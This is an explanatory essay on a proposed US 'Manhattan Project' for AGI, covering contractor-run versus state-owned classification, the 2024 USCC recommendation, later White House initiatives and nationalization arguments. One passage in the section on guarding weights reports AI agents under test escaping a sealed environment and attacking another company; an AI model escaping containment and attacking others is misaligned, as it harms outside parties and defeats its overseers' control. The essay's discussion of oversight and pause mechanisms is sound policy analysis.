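# A Manhattan Project for AGI, and whether a contractor-run government AI project counts as state-owned

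## State-directed AI projects and exemptions for state-owned systems

A state-directed AI project is one in which a government sets the goals for developing artificial intelligence, regardless of who owns the equipment or employs the staff. In the United States, the usual model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Companies and a university ran its main sites under government contracts. An AI version would very probably also depend on private companies, since they now do most of the cutting-edge work in AI.

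Anyone drafting an international agreement that exempts state-owned AI systems faces the question of whether the exemption covers systems that private firms build for a government. For example, a government might have firms build its most powerful system on public land and with public money, using the firms' engineers and perhaps their earlier models. The government could argue that the system is exempt because the state ordered it and paid for it. A rival government could respond that a company employs everyone who built the system and may still own it. The answer depends on how the exemption is worded and on who owns and controls the system.

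### AGI, frontier developers and model weights

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains. This working definition comes from the *2024 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2024), in which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission added that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a much stronger standard. The difference hardly matters for classifying a project, but AGI's generality does, because a system that can do any kind of cognitive work has no single use by which to label it.

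A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. California's 2025 law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law also defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Together the weights make up the trained model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it.

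*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 paper that compares AI with earlier dual-use technologies, notes that model weights can spread around the world within hours, while nuclear capability cannot. A reactor stands on one site, but identical weights can be in a company's data center and a government's secure facility at the same time, under different terms in each place.

### From purchase to ownership

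State involvement in AI development is mildest when an agency buys access to a model on commercial terms, the company sells the same model to other customers, and the agency has no say in what the company trains next.

Under direction by contract, the government pays for development as well as access, and the contract may specify what the company builds, how it guards the weights and who may work on them. The commission's proposal, which includes multiyear contracting authority and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, fits this description. Soft nationalization is the growth of state control over private developers through contracts, security rules and other means, without a change of ownership. Nationalization proper is the transfer of a private company or its assets into state ownership.

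Government control can increase along this range without a matching increase in government ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats direct government control of a single AGI project as the extreme end of the spectrum, but argues that even this would not require literal nationalization. A project that monopolised the necessary computing power could in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. Companies would then keep their shareholders and property but be unable to compete, which is much the same practical result as nationalization.

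*The End of the Foundation Model Era* similarly argues that governments have sought control over strategic applications of dual-use technology and left the underlying science alone. That is fair about the science, but it understates how much else governments have owned. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission kept title to the fissile material, the plants and the related equipment, while universities and corporations did the technical work. A government that wanted the same arrangement for AI would have to decide which assets to own. The model weights are the obvious candidate, though a company that had spent years and billions of dollars on them would be reluctant to give them up.

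Much of the literature classifies AGI projects by who leads them. For development costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies three possible builders: large technology companies, national governments, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and private firms. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) contrast a "US National Project", in which the government races to develop advanced AI, with a "Light-Touch" world of lightly regulated private development. These categories are more useful for discussing strategy than for determining legal status, since a government contractor could be classed as private because it employs the staff, or as governmental because the government directs its work. Barnett and Scher list as a research question how a centralized national project could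 bring in other domestic and foreign AI projects.

### Three ways to own and run a facility

The US government uses more exact terms, which distinguish the owner of a facility from the organisation that runs it. This gives three common arrangements.

| Model | Owner of site and equipment | Who runs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, government-operated (GOGO) | Government | Government employees | National Energy Technology Laboratory |
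| Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) | Government | A private contractor with its own staff | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Contractor-owned, contractor-operated (COCO) | Private firm | The same firm | A commercial arms manufacturer's own factory |

The government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model grew out of the rearmament of 1940, when the government's own arsenals could meet only about five percent of projected munitions needs. The War Department financed and owned new plants, and experienced manufacturers supplied managers and workers without the delays of civil service hiring. At the wartime peak there were 77 such ammunition plants. The Manhattan Project applied the same model to nuclear production, and today the Department of Energy runs sixteen of its seventeen national laboratories through management and operating contracts with private bodies.

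A frontier developer that trains a model in its own data center and sells the work to the government is a contractor-owned, contractor-operated (COCO) supplier. If the government built the data center, bought the chips and hired the same developer to run it, the project would be government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). Some cases could be mixed, such as a company that installs its own chips in a federal building or rents computing time from a second company whose data center stands on federal land. These labels date from an age of factories and describe sites and equipment, so they do not settle who owns a model that leaves the site as a file.

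### Exemption by owner and exemption by use

An owner-based exemption excludes a system or facility from an agreement because a state owns it, or both owns and operates it. A use-based exemption excludes a system or activity because of its purpose, such as national defence, regardless of who owns it.

An exemption for state-owned systems and an exemption for national defence can give opposite results for the same system. A government-owned model that forecasts crop yields is covered by the ownership exemption but not the defence exemption. If a company owns a model and runs it solely to plan military operations for a defence ministry, the defence exemption covers it, but the model would still be subject to the agreement if only state-owned systems were exempt.

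States have reasons to want an exemption in any agreement that touches security. An exemption keeps foreign inspectors away from secret work and spares a government from limits that its rivals may not observe, so the government gives up less by joining. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on why ratification of Europe's AI convention has been slow, suggests that many governments may be wary of international frameworks that could limit how they regulate at home, especially if competitors do not take on similar duties as quickly.

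Ownership is also comparatively easy to prove, because a government can produce a deed or a contract without revealing what a system does. But ownership can change quickly. A government could buy a model's weights shortly before an inspection, license them back to the developer and claim the exemption, even though the same people kept doing the same work on the same machines. Drafters could address this with a rule on transfers, or by requiring the state to operate the system as well as own it, but an operating requirement would make it doubtful whether any contractor-run facility qualified.

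The case for exempting AI systems by use is that military activity already has its own body of law. The Slovenian presidency of the EU Council proposed leaving military AI out of the EU's AI Act because defence policy falls under public international law, which it considered the better framework. A briefing on the draft by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quotes this passage and its limit. A system developed exclusively for military purposes would fall under the Act if someone used it for anything else, so the exemption depends on how a system is used, regardless of who owns it.

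The national security exemption is easy to stretch. In a report on the European convention, SecurityWeek objected that in times of high geopolitical tension a nation can define almost anything as a matter of national security. AGI would make this worse, because the same model could plan a military campaign and help design a vaccine. To tell these uses apart, an outside inspector would need access to records of use, which are what a defence ministry most wants to hide.

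No AI treaty in force appears to exempt systems based on who owns them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the OECD's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the first legally binding international instrument in the field, has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and as of September 2026 it had one, which the European Union deposited in May. The United States has signed but not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Even in force, the convention would not exempt state-owned systems as such, because its exemptions depend on purpose and stage of development, according to the text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). An ownership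 exemption for AI is so far only a drafting option, and negotiators who chose it would have to define "owned".

### Facts that could decide the classification

Six facts could bear on whether a project belongs to the state:

- Who holds title to the buildings and chips? Deeds and purchase records make this the easiest fact to establish, though a site may have one owner and the chips inside it another.
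- Who holds title to the weights? The contract may give them to the government, leave them with the company, or leave them with the company and grant the government a licence.
- Who employs the staff? In a GOCO laboratory the contractor does, even where the work is secret and the government is the main customer.
- Where does the money come from? Public money is suggestive but weak evidence by itself, because governments pay for a great many things that they never own.
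- Who has the power to set the purpose? This is the purpose test: may the government decide what the facility is for, or may the company?
- What is the system actually used for? The answer can change after the other five are settled, and can differ between two copies of the same weights.

The first five facts point to the firm when a company develops a model with its own money and sells it on the open market, and to the state when a government-operated laboratory trains its own model with its own staff. In a contractor-run project, some point to the firm and others to the state. The government might own the site and pay the bills while the firm employs everyone and keeps the weights, or the firm might own the machines while the government holds the weights and decides on every training run.

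Ownership can be finely divided among the government, a contractor and its employees. Sandia National Laboratories is a GOCO laboratory that a subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell runs for the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency. A Sandia employee wrote *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power. According to its acknowledgements, the employee owns the written work, the Honeywell subsidiary does not, and the US government keeps an irrevocable, worldwide licence to publish or reproduce it for government purposes. Model weights are far more valuable than a paper, and a contract for an AGI project would surely treat them differently. But the example shows that the government can own a laboratory without owning what people produce there.

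Small differences in wording therefore have large effects. Suppose the government owns the buildings, the chips and the weights, and a company runs the project with its own staff. An exemption for systems that a state "owns" would cover the project with little dispute. If the exemption were for systems that a state "owns and operates", the government would have to show that the company's operation counts as its own, and its best evidence would be its power to set the project's purpose. If the company instead kept title to everything and worked solely on government orders, neither exemption would apply, and the project would remain subject to the agreement even if the government directed every step of the work.

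## The 2024 US-China Commission recommendation and what followed

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body, in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Mike Kuiken, a commissioner, recalled in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress went ahead with normal trade relations but wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch. The party leaders in Congress appoint the twelve commissioners, who have backgrounds in congressional staff work, security and economic policy. They usually hold six hearings a year, each with a Republican and a Democratic co-chair, and then publish a report of about 800 pages.

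The commission can only recommend laws, and Congress has no duty to vote on its proposals. The letter that opens USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) offers 32 recommendations "for congressional consideration". All twelve members voted to approve the report, which shows bipartisan agreement on the document as a whole but not how strongly each member felt about any single item.

### What the commission asked for

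The commissioners listed the AGI project first among the ten recommendations they considered most important. They urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Specifically, they recommended multiyear contracting authority and corresponding funding for the executive branch, and a top priority rating for the goods the project would need.

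Multiyear contracting authority addresses a weakness in how the US government normally pays for things. Congress appropriates most money one year at a time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, for example, describes a defence spending bill that runs from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027. Research and procurement money often stays available for a second or third year, but officials generally may not promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated. An agency that wants a company's services for five years therefore tends to sign for one year, with an option on each of the other four. The company has to be ready to work for all five years even though the government can end the arrangement after any of them.

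Under a multiyear contract, the agency commits at the start to buying goods or services for several years, usually up to five, but pays for them from each year's appropriation. If Congress later refuses the money, the agency cancels the contract and pays the company a sum agreed in advance. This protection matters to a firm deciding whether to build a data center, because construction and power connections can take years and lenders want assurance that the customer will still be buying when the work is done.

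Congress already allows multiyear contracts, but sparingly. For large weapons purchases, it tends to grant the authority one programme at a time. For example, a defence bill reproduced by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor would allow a multiyear purchase of the CH-53K heavy-lift helicopter. The ordinary rules for multiyear military purchases also require a stable design and modest technical risk. A helicopter already in production can meet those requirements, but nobody has a design for AGI. The commission asked for "broad" authority, and Congress would probably have to relax the usual conditions to provide it.

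The eligible firms were "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". The first three categories cover developers that train models and companies that rent out computing power. "Others" is broad enough to include chipmakers, power suppliers, universities and the contractors that run the national laboratories.

Even broad authority would not guarantee steady funding. When Congress fails to pass a spending bill on time, it usually extends the previous year's funding through a continuing resolution, which generally prevents agencies from starting new programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee noted that fiscal 2025 was the first time the US military had operated under such a resolution for a full year. An AGI project due to begin that year could have been delayed by twelve months.

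### How a DX rating works

The commission's second request was for the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items in the AI ecosystem. The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act that tells US suppliers which orders to fill first. There are three levels:

- An unrated order is ordinary business and gives way to any rated order.
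- A DO order, the usual rating for defence work, goes ahead of unrated orders.
- A DX order goes ahead of both. The Pentagon reserves this rating for a small number of programmes of the highest national priority, such as strategic missiles.

Suppose a factory in Ohio can finish one large power transformer in March. A city utility placed an unrated order for it a year ago. A naval shipyard then places a DO order for March delivery, and the utility drops to second place. Next, a company building a data center for the AGI project places a DX order. The factory must send the March transformer to the data center and the next one to the shipyard, while the utility waits for the third. The factory must also pass the DX rating on to its own suppliers, so the data center's order gets priority at the steel mill too. The factory may not charge the data center extra for priority, and the law protects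 it from damages if the utility sues over the delay.

If two DX orders conflict, the one with the earlier required delivery date generally takes priority. An AGI data center would therefore have no automatic advantage over a missile programme with the same rating. Such conflicts would become more common as the Pentagon rated more goods DX. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover a very large share of the electronics and power equipment that American companies buy.

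The DX rating would help less with chips than with transformers. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, is an American company and would have to fill DX orders first. But its most advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, where US officials cannot enforce the rating. The rating could change who receives the existing supply of those chips without increasing it.

It would also make the choice of contractor more important. A developer working on the government's project could obtain equipment ahead of its commercial rivals, at the normal price, as long as the equipment was for the project. Its rivals would keep their property and customers but might wait much longer for a power connection.

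The government can also use the Defense Production Act as a threat. In 2026 the Pentagon warned Anthropic that it might use the act to override the company's limits on military use of its Claude models.

### What the commission left open

Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific funding plan. The Manhattan Project comparison does not provide a figure either, because the cost of training frontier models has little to do with the cost of enriching uranium in 1944.

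The commission's recommendation also included no safety requirements, though Congress or the contracting agency could require companies to test models and protect their weights. It called for a pace and scale "consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", a standard that depends on how fast competitors are moving.

Ownership of the weights is also unresolved. The government could arguably "acquire" an AGI capability either by taking title to the weights or by only licensing them, since it can acquire a capability without owning what provides it.

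The commission also did not choose an operator or specify whether the government or a contractor would own the facilities (GOCO or COCO). Its historical model, the Manhattan Project, suggests government-owned sites, but its proposed contracts with cloud and data center companies suggest that much of the equipment would remain privately owned.

Whichever arrangement Congress chose, the recommendation describes government contracts with private firms, not nationalization. Contracting authority lets an agency make agreements with companies, and a DX rating requires suppliers to prioritize the rated orders. Neither gives the state a company's shares, buildings or model weights. Congress would have to pass a separate law to take those, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners.

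The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses government shareholding mainly as a way of spreading the wealth that AI produces. If the government bought a tenth of a developer, it would own part of the company, but the company would still own the weights. A contract clause giving the government title to one model might therefore support a claim of state ownership better than a minority stake would.

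### The evidence for a race

Critics soon objected that the commission had shown little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. According to the AI passage in the executive summary of the USCC report, the United States led in most of the ingredients of AI, such as computing power, models and training data, while China was advancing rapidly and had found some ways around export controls. These are reasons to expect strong competition in AI, but they do not show that the Chinese government had committed itself to AGI as a goal or was spending on the scale that a Manhattan Project would suggest.

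Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal. Digital Watch reported that he cited rapid Chinese progress towards AGI and warned that it could shift the balance of power. He also suggested easing data center rules to speed up construction. His argument does not depend on an official Chinese AGI programme, because if the first country to build AGI gained a lasting advantage, the United States might want to move early even without proof that China was trying.

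Discussing the commission's work with ChinaTalk after its 2025 report, Kuiken said that Congress deals every day with the most pressing problems, while the commission looks at or beyond the horizon. That is a good reason to raise AGI before the evidence is complete, but a weaker reason to recommend a race, since a national programme would give China grounds to start its own.

A Chinese race to AGI seems less central to the commission's argument in its later work. USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), a staff paper, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but concentrates on China's open models and manufacturing base. Open models reduce the computing power needed to put AI to work, and factories that use them generate data that helps improve the next generation of industrial systems. The paper warns that China may gain an advantage this way even if controls on computing power for training succeed. If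 that is right, an American AGI project would not address much of the problem.

According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relayed a CNBC report, the commission's 2026 annual report found that Chinese chipmakers still trailed Nvidia and other American companies. It judged that the gap in available computing power was still significant, mainly because of US export restrictions. This makes it hard to argue that the United States needed an emergency programme to avoid falling behind. It does not rule out a Chinese attempt at AGI, however, and Chinese companies had gained access to advanced chips through data centers in countries such as Malaysia.

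Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finding body, according to Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. He thinks letting technology executives speak frankly to the commission's members would carry risks for China and bring little strategic benefit. The commission may therefore have trouble collecting the evidence its critics want.

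### Congress and the later reports

Congress does not appear to have created the AGI programme by December 2026. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 addressed AGI through a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, not a project to build AGI. In August 2026, nearly two years after the commission's recommendation, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner, who are from opposite parties, drafted a U.S. Senate bill, the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require an official report on China's power in AI.

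The commission moved on to other priorities in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress*, published on November 18, 2025. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* described the report's ten main proposals. The first was a single agency for export controls and sanctions. Another would have had foreign customers rent access to advanced American chips through the cloud instead of buying them. The commission also proposed a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, which Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) presented as a sweeping national initiative.

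None of the proposals The Tribune described was a programme to build AGI. However, the second item on the list, which concerned the race with China in advanced technologies, including AI, was in a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether the commission renewed or developed its 2024 idea there.

In August 2026 the commission published a study of data. It argued that leading American developers had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically gathering data that web crawlers cannot reach, from companies and the physical world, according to 观察者网, citing Reuters. Kuiken said that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation.

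The annual report followed on November 18, 2026. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and lists AI, chips and data security as the main concerns. The technology chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI production, from silicon wafers to model weights.

A new Congress was about to take over these questions. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lau, Frame and colleagues reported that Democrats had won majorities in both the House and the Senate in the November elections. The incoming chairs promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the government, but had not yet made clear what AI legislation they would pursue. In the outgoing Congress, a scandal over chip sales had led to a push for tighter export controls in the year-end defence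 bill.

### What the White House did

The executive branch acted without waiting for Congress. The Trump administration launched a scientific AI programme in November 2025, secured a voluntary agreement with leading companies in September 2026 and formed a task force in October. These initiatives differ in what they imply for ownership:

| Initiative | Who owns the assets | Who operates them | Who holds the weights |
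|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | The government owns the national laboratory sites and most of their supercomputers; companies own the systems behind their cloud credits | Mainly laboratory contractors; companies run their own clouds | Companies keep those of their commercial models; the position is unclear for models trained on the federal platform |
| White House Accord | The companies | The companies | The companies |
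| Super Intelligence Force | No AI assets announced | No AI facility to operate | No weights announced |

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in scientific research, by executive order in November 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Department of Energy leads the effort and is to combine its national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data in one system. The goal is a closed loop in which AI helps design experiments and learns from the results. The order also provides for training what it calls scientific foundation models, as McKenzie reported for the American Institute of Physics. These are large models trained on federal research data.

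The order revived the Manhattan Project comparison. *White House Launches Genesis Mission*, an article on a technology news site, notes that the order likens the mission's urgency to that of the wartime project. A 2026 White House science report presented Genesis as the Manhattan Project's successor, according to Everglade's *The Genesis Mission*. The comparison suits the institutions better than the goal. Several of the laboratories trace their origins to the wartime programme, but Genesis is meant to speed up research in fields such as energy and medicine, and the administration has not tasked it with acquiring AGI.

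In July 2026 the White House extended the Genesis Mission to more than 15 federal agencies, as announced in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, these agencies would share the Energy Department's platform. The Department of Veterans Affairs planned to use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on health records and genetic data to detect disease earlier. The Pentagon and the nuclear security agency planned to use AI to design and test components for conventional and nuclear weapons. The same platform would therefore serve both civilian medicine and nuclear weapons work, which would make it awkward to classify by use.

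Private companies are involved at almost every stage. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reported that large teams applying for a $293 million round of funding had to include a private partner. More companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofits took part in the first 278 awards. The Genesis Mission Consortium was set up in February 2026 so that companies and public bodies could pool their expertise. By July its members had committed more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

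In October 2026 eleven technology companies pledged a further $2.4 billion. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* listed $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and six smaller pledges. The companies promised computing credits and software tools rather than cash, and the White House did not say how it had valued them or over what period they would arrive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. If the credits were valued at list price, they could cost the companies much less than the announced total.

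When a company pledges credits, the government receives a service and owns nothing new. A researcher who spends an Amazon Web Services credit uses machines that Amazon owns and manages in its own data center. A scientist with a credit for a commercial model can send it questions, but the developer keeps the weights.

The national laboratories stand on government sites, but the equipment inside can have a different owner. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes two new computing systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Discovery and Lux. When the Energy Department announced its partnership with AMD on these systems in 2025, an official said that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power.

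Who will hold the weights of models trained on the federal platform is less clear. The executive order told the Energy Department to set policies on the ownership and licensing of intellectual property from the mission, so the answer may vary by agreement. The case for calling the veterans' health models state-owned would be strong if the government kept the weights, since it would already own the records and probably the computers. The case would be much weaker for a model that a company brought to the laboratory and refined with federal data. *White House Orders AI for Science*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, stressed that the mission would share government data and resources with leading AI companies. Some of the value of public data could therefore end up in weights that a private developer holds.

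Genesis is based on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. At a summit on the mission, Senators Mike Lee and Mark Warner discussed writing the programme into law, according to Everglade. A statute could make the programme more durable and settle who owns the models.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. Trump said in a post, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, that the companies had "confirmed their responsibilities to the American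 People".

The accord does not affect ownership. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed as private companies and kept their data centers, staff and model weights. An outside auditor may learn much about how a company handles a model without acquiring any right to it. The accord would therefore give the United States little basis to claim that the signatories' systems belonged to the state. The companies promised to supervise themselves and the government did not order any work from them, so the accord does not amount to direction by contract either.

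Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls it a task force that will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the other leading members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

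The force's job is to coordinate federal policy so that the United States keeps its lead in AI. It is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and the administration has not announced any data center or model for it to run. Clayton's view is close to the commission's reasoning in 2024. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". But someone who believes the country must come first could still want the government to build the system, buy it or leave the work to private firms.

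The force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's proper role. If that period runs from the October 4 announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. If the force's members favour a government AGI project, they will have to address the questions of money and ownership that the commission left open.

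## Arguments for and against nationalizing frontier AI

Some supporters of putting the US government in charge of frontier AI want to beat China to AGI, while others want to take a dangerous and profitable technology away from the few people who own it. Their proposals differ accordingly, and most stop well short of nationalization.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024 with *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) set out their firm Gladstone AI's view of how such a project could succeed or fail, based on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designed safeguards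 for a government-led project without taking a side on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a joint project with US allies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if investors lose faith in them. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, by the journalist Ackerman (2026), proposes taking AI companies from their owners without compensation.

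| Design | Author and date | Owner | Operator | Who sets the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A joint venture; the split between state and companies is open | Merged AI developers and cloud companies | National security officials, with a role for Congress |
| America's Superintelligence Project | Harris and Harris, 2025 | A public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy; investors keep a claim on profits | AI developers | The government |
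| Centralized AGI project | Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | Open; companies need not lose their property | A single project under government control | The executive branch and a board with legal powers |
| US-led allied partnership | Belfield, 2024 | Open; governments, companies and investors share the cost | Companies, as in the F-35 fighter programme | The United States and its allies |
| National AI laboratories | Schneier and Sanders, 2026 | The public | Public agencies | The public, through Congress |
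| Expropriation | Ackerman, 2026 | The public, without payment to the old owners | Open | The public |
| Soft nationalization | AI governance researchers, 2024 | Companies | Companies | Companies, within limits that the government tightens |

Only the two 2026 proposals clearly make the public the owner. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and concedes that this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. He notes that private firms help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

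Soft nationalization could give the government substantial control over AI companies without any transfer of shares. The government might first require reports on large training runs, then station officials inside the companies, and later demand board seats or a veto over senior appointments. It could stop once its security concerns were satisfied. People who expect this course doubt that the government would take on the political and legal difficulties of a full takeover when milder measures might be enough.

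### Protecting weights from foreign governments

A state that steals a developer's model weights avoids paying for the research and computing that produced them. Aschenbrenner argues that China will eventually make such theft a top priority and that no private company can withstand that effort alone. He expects researchers on a government project to work in secure rooms after extreme vetting, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. The state would also guard the data centers against physical attack.

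Companies probably do not protect their model weights well enough. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Defending against a foreign state requires the fourth or fifth. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that RAND also found companies might be unable to prevent theft by well-resourced states without government help.

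Harris and Harris make the stronger claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. People inside the companies told them that foreign states were regularly stealing weights. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did. These accounts are anonymous and parts of the published text are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check how much theft has occurred.

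Even if the claims are right, they show a need for state help rather than state ownership. Intelligence agencies can vet a company's staff and warn it of attacks, and soldiers can guard a private data center. Harris and Harris themselves want better security at existing developers whether or not a national project follows.

Government control has not always kept secrets safe either. The army guarded Los Alamos closely during the war, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working there, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A single AGI project would put the best model weights and researchers in one place, which would make them easier to guard but would also expose them all to one successful spy. The project would also rely on the industry's existing suppliers. According to Harris and Harris, American data centers depend on Chinese-made components, some of which could be used for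 surveillance or sabotage, and replacing those suppliers would take years.

People also dispute whether AI differs from other technologies that the military uses but does not own. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it with electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter replied that those industries have no single "hard part" for a spy to steal. AGI has its weights, and it may also depend on secret training methods that researchers carry in their heads. That distinction is fair, and it explains why the government might want control over people as well as buildings. But the government would get that control through security rules rather than ownership of the weights.

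Better guards would not deal with every danger either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly sealed computing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) uses the episode to show how much harder it is to control an AI system than a nuclear warhead. A government laboratory running the same agents would have faced the same problem.

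### Time to be careful

Any company that slows down can fall behind its competitors. Suppose the leading American developer is two months ahead of the next American company and twelve months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it pauses for three months to investigate a worrying test result, it falls behind its American rival. If the American companies had merged, the same pause would leave them nine months ahead of the Chinese company. Aschenbrenner wants a national project partly so that it can use some of its lead to work on safety.

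Hastings-Woodhouse describes the oversight such a project would need. Technical staff would report to its leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. Either the staff or the leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before moving to the next stage, the project would have to make the case that continuing was safe, and a board of technical experts could reject it. Congress would give the board legal authority over key decisions.

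She would also have the project remain free to give up on AGI if it could not find a safe way to build it. This part of her proposal is the hardest to reconcile with the commission's 2024 recommendation, because an organisation meant to win a race has a strong reason to play down bad news. Its director, for example, might have told Congress for years that the country's safety depended on finishing first.

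The wartime bomb project is not an encouraging precedent. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, secrecy rules suppressed dissent from atomic scientists who raised concerns about the military use of their work. The need to beat Germany remained a justification for the work after the German threat had largely faded. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes legal protection for whistleblowers and a channel for dissent, in which a representative argues an anonymous employee's case until it is resolved. This channel might help with a disagreement about test results, but it would be less useful to an employee who thought the whole project was a mistake.

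The argument also depends on the United States having a lead it can use up. Harris and Harris say that the country has no real lead until it secures its developers, because China can steal whatever those developers discover. They would therefore secure the research before speeding it up. In the example above, a theft in the second month of the pause would reduce the twelve-month lead to almost nothing.

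Companies sometimes act cautiously without a merger. Gibbons mentions that OpenAI delayed its most advanced model and that Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group so they could fix security weaknesses, though she considers these steps modest. Regulation could also let every American company pause at once, because none would lose its place to a rival that ignored the rule. Aschenbrenner thinks regulators would be too slow if AI systems began to improve AI within months. He may be right about the speed, but his alternative requires officials to make sound decisions just as fast, and he admits he is not confident a government project would be competent.

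### Public authority and the power of a president

Democracies do not let private citizens command nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that if AGI led to systems of comparable military power, it would be reckless to leave them under the command of a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He observes that the special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", while courts, elections and military law have been used for centuries.

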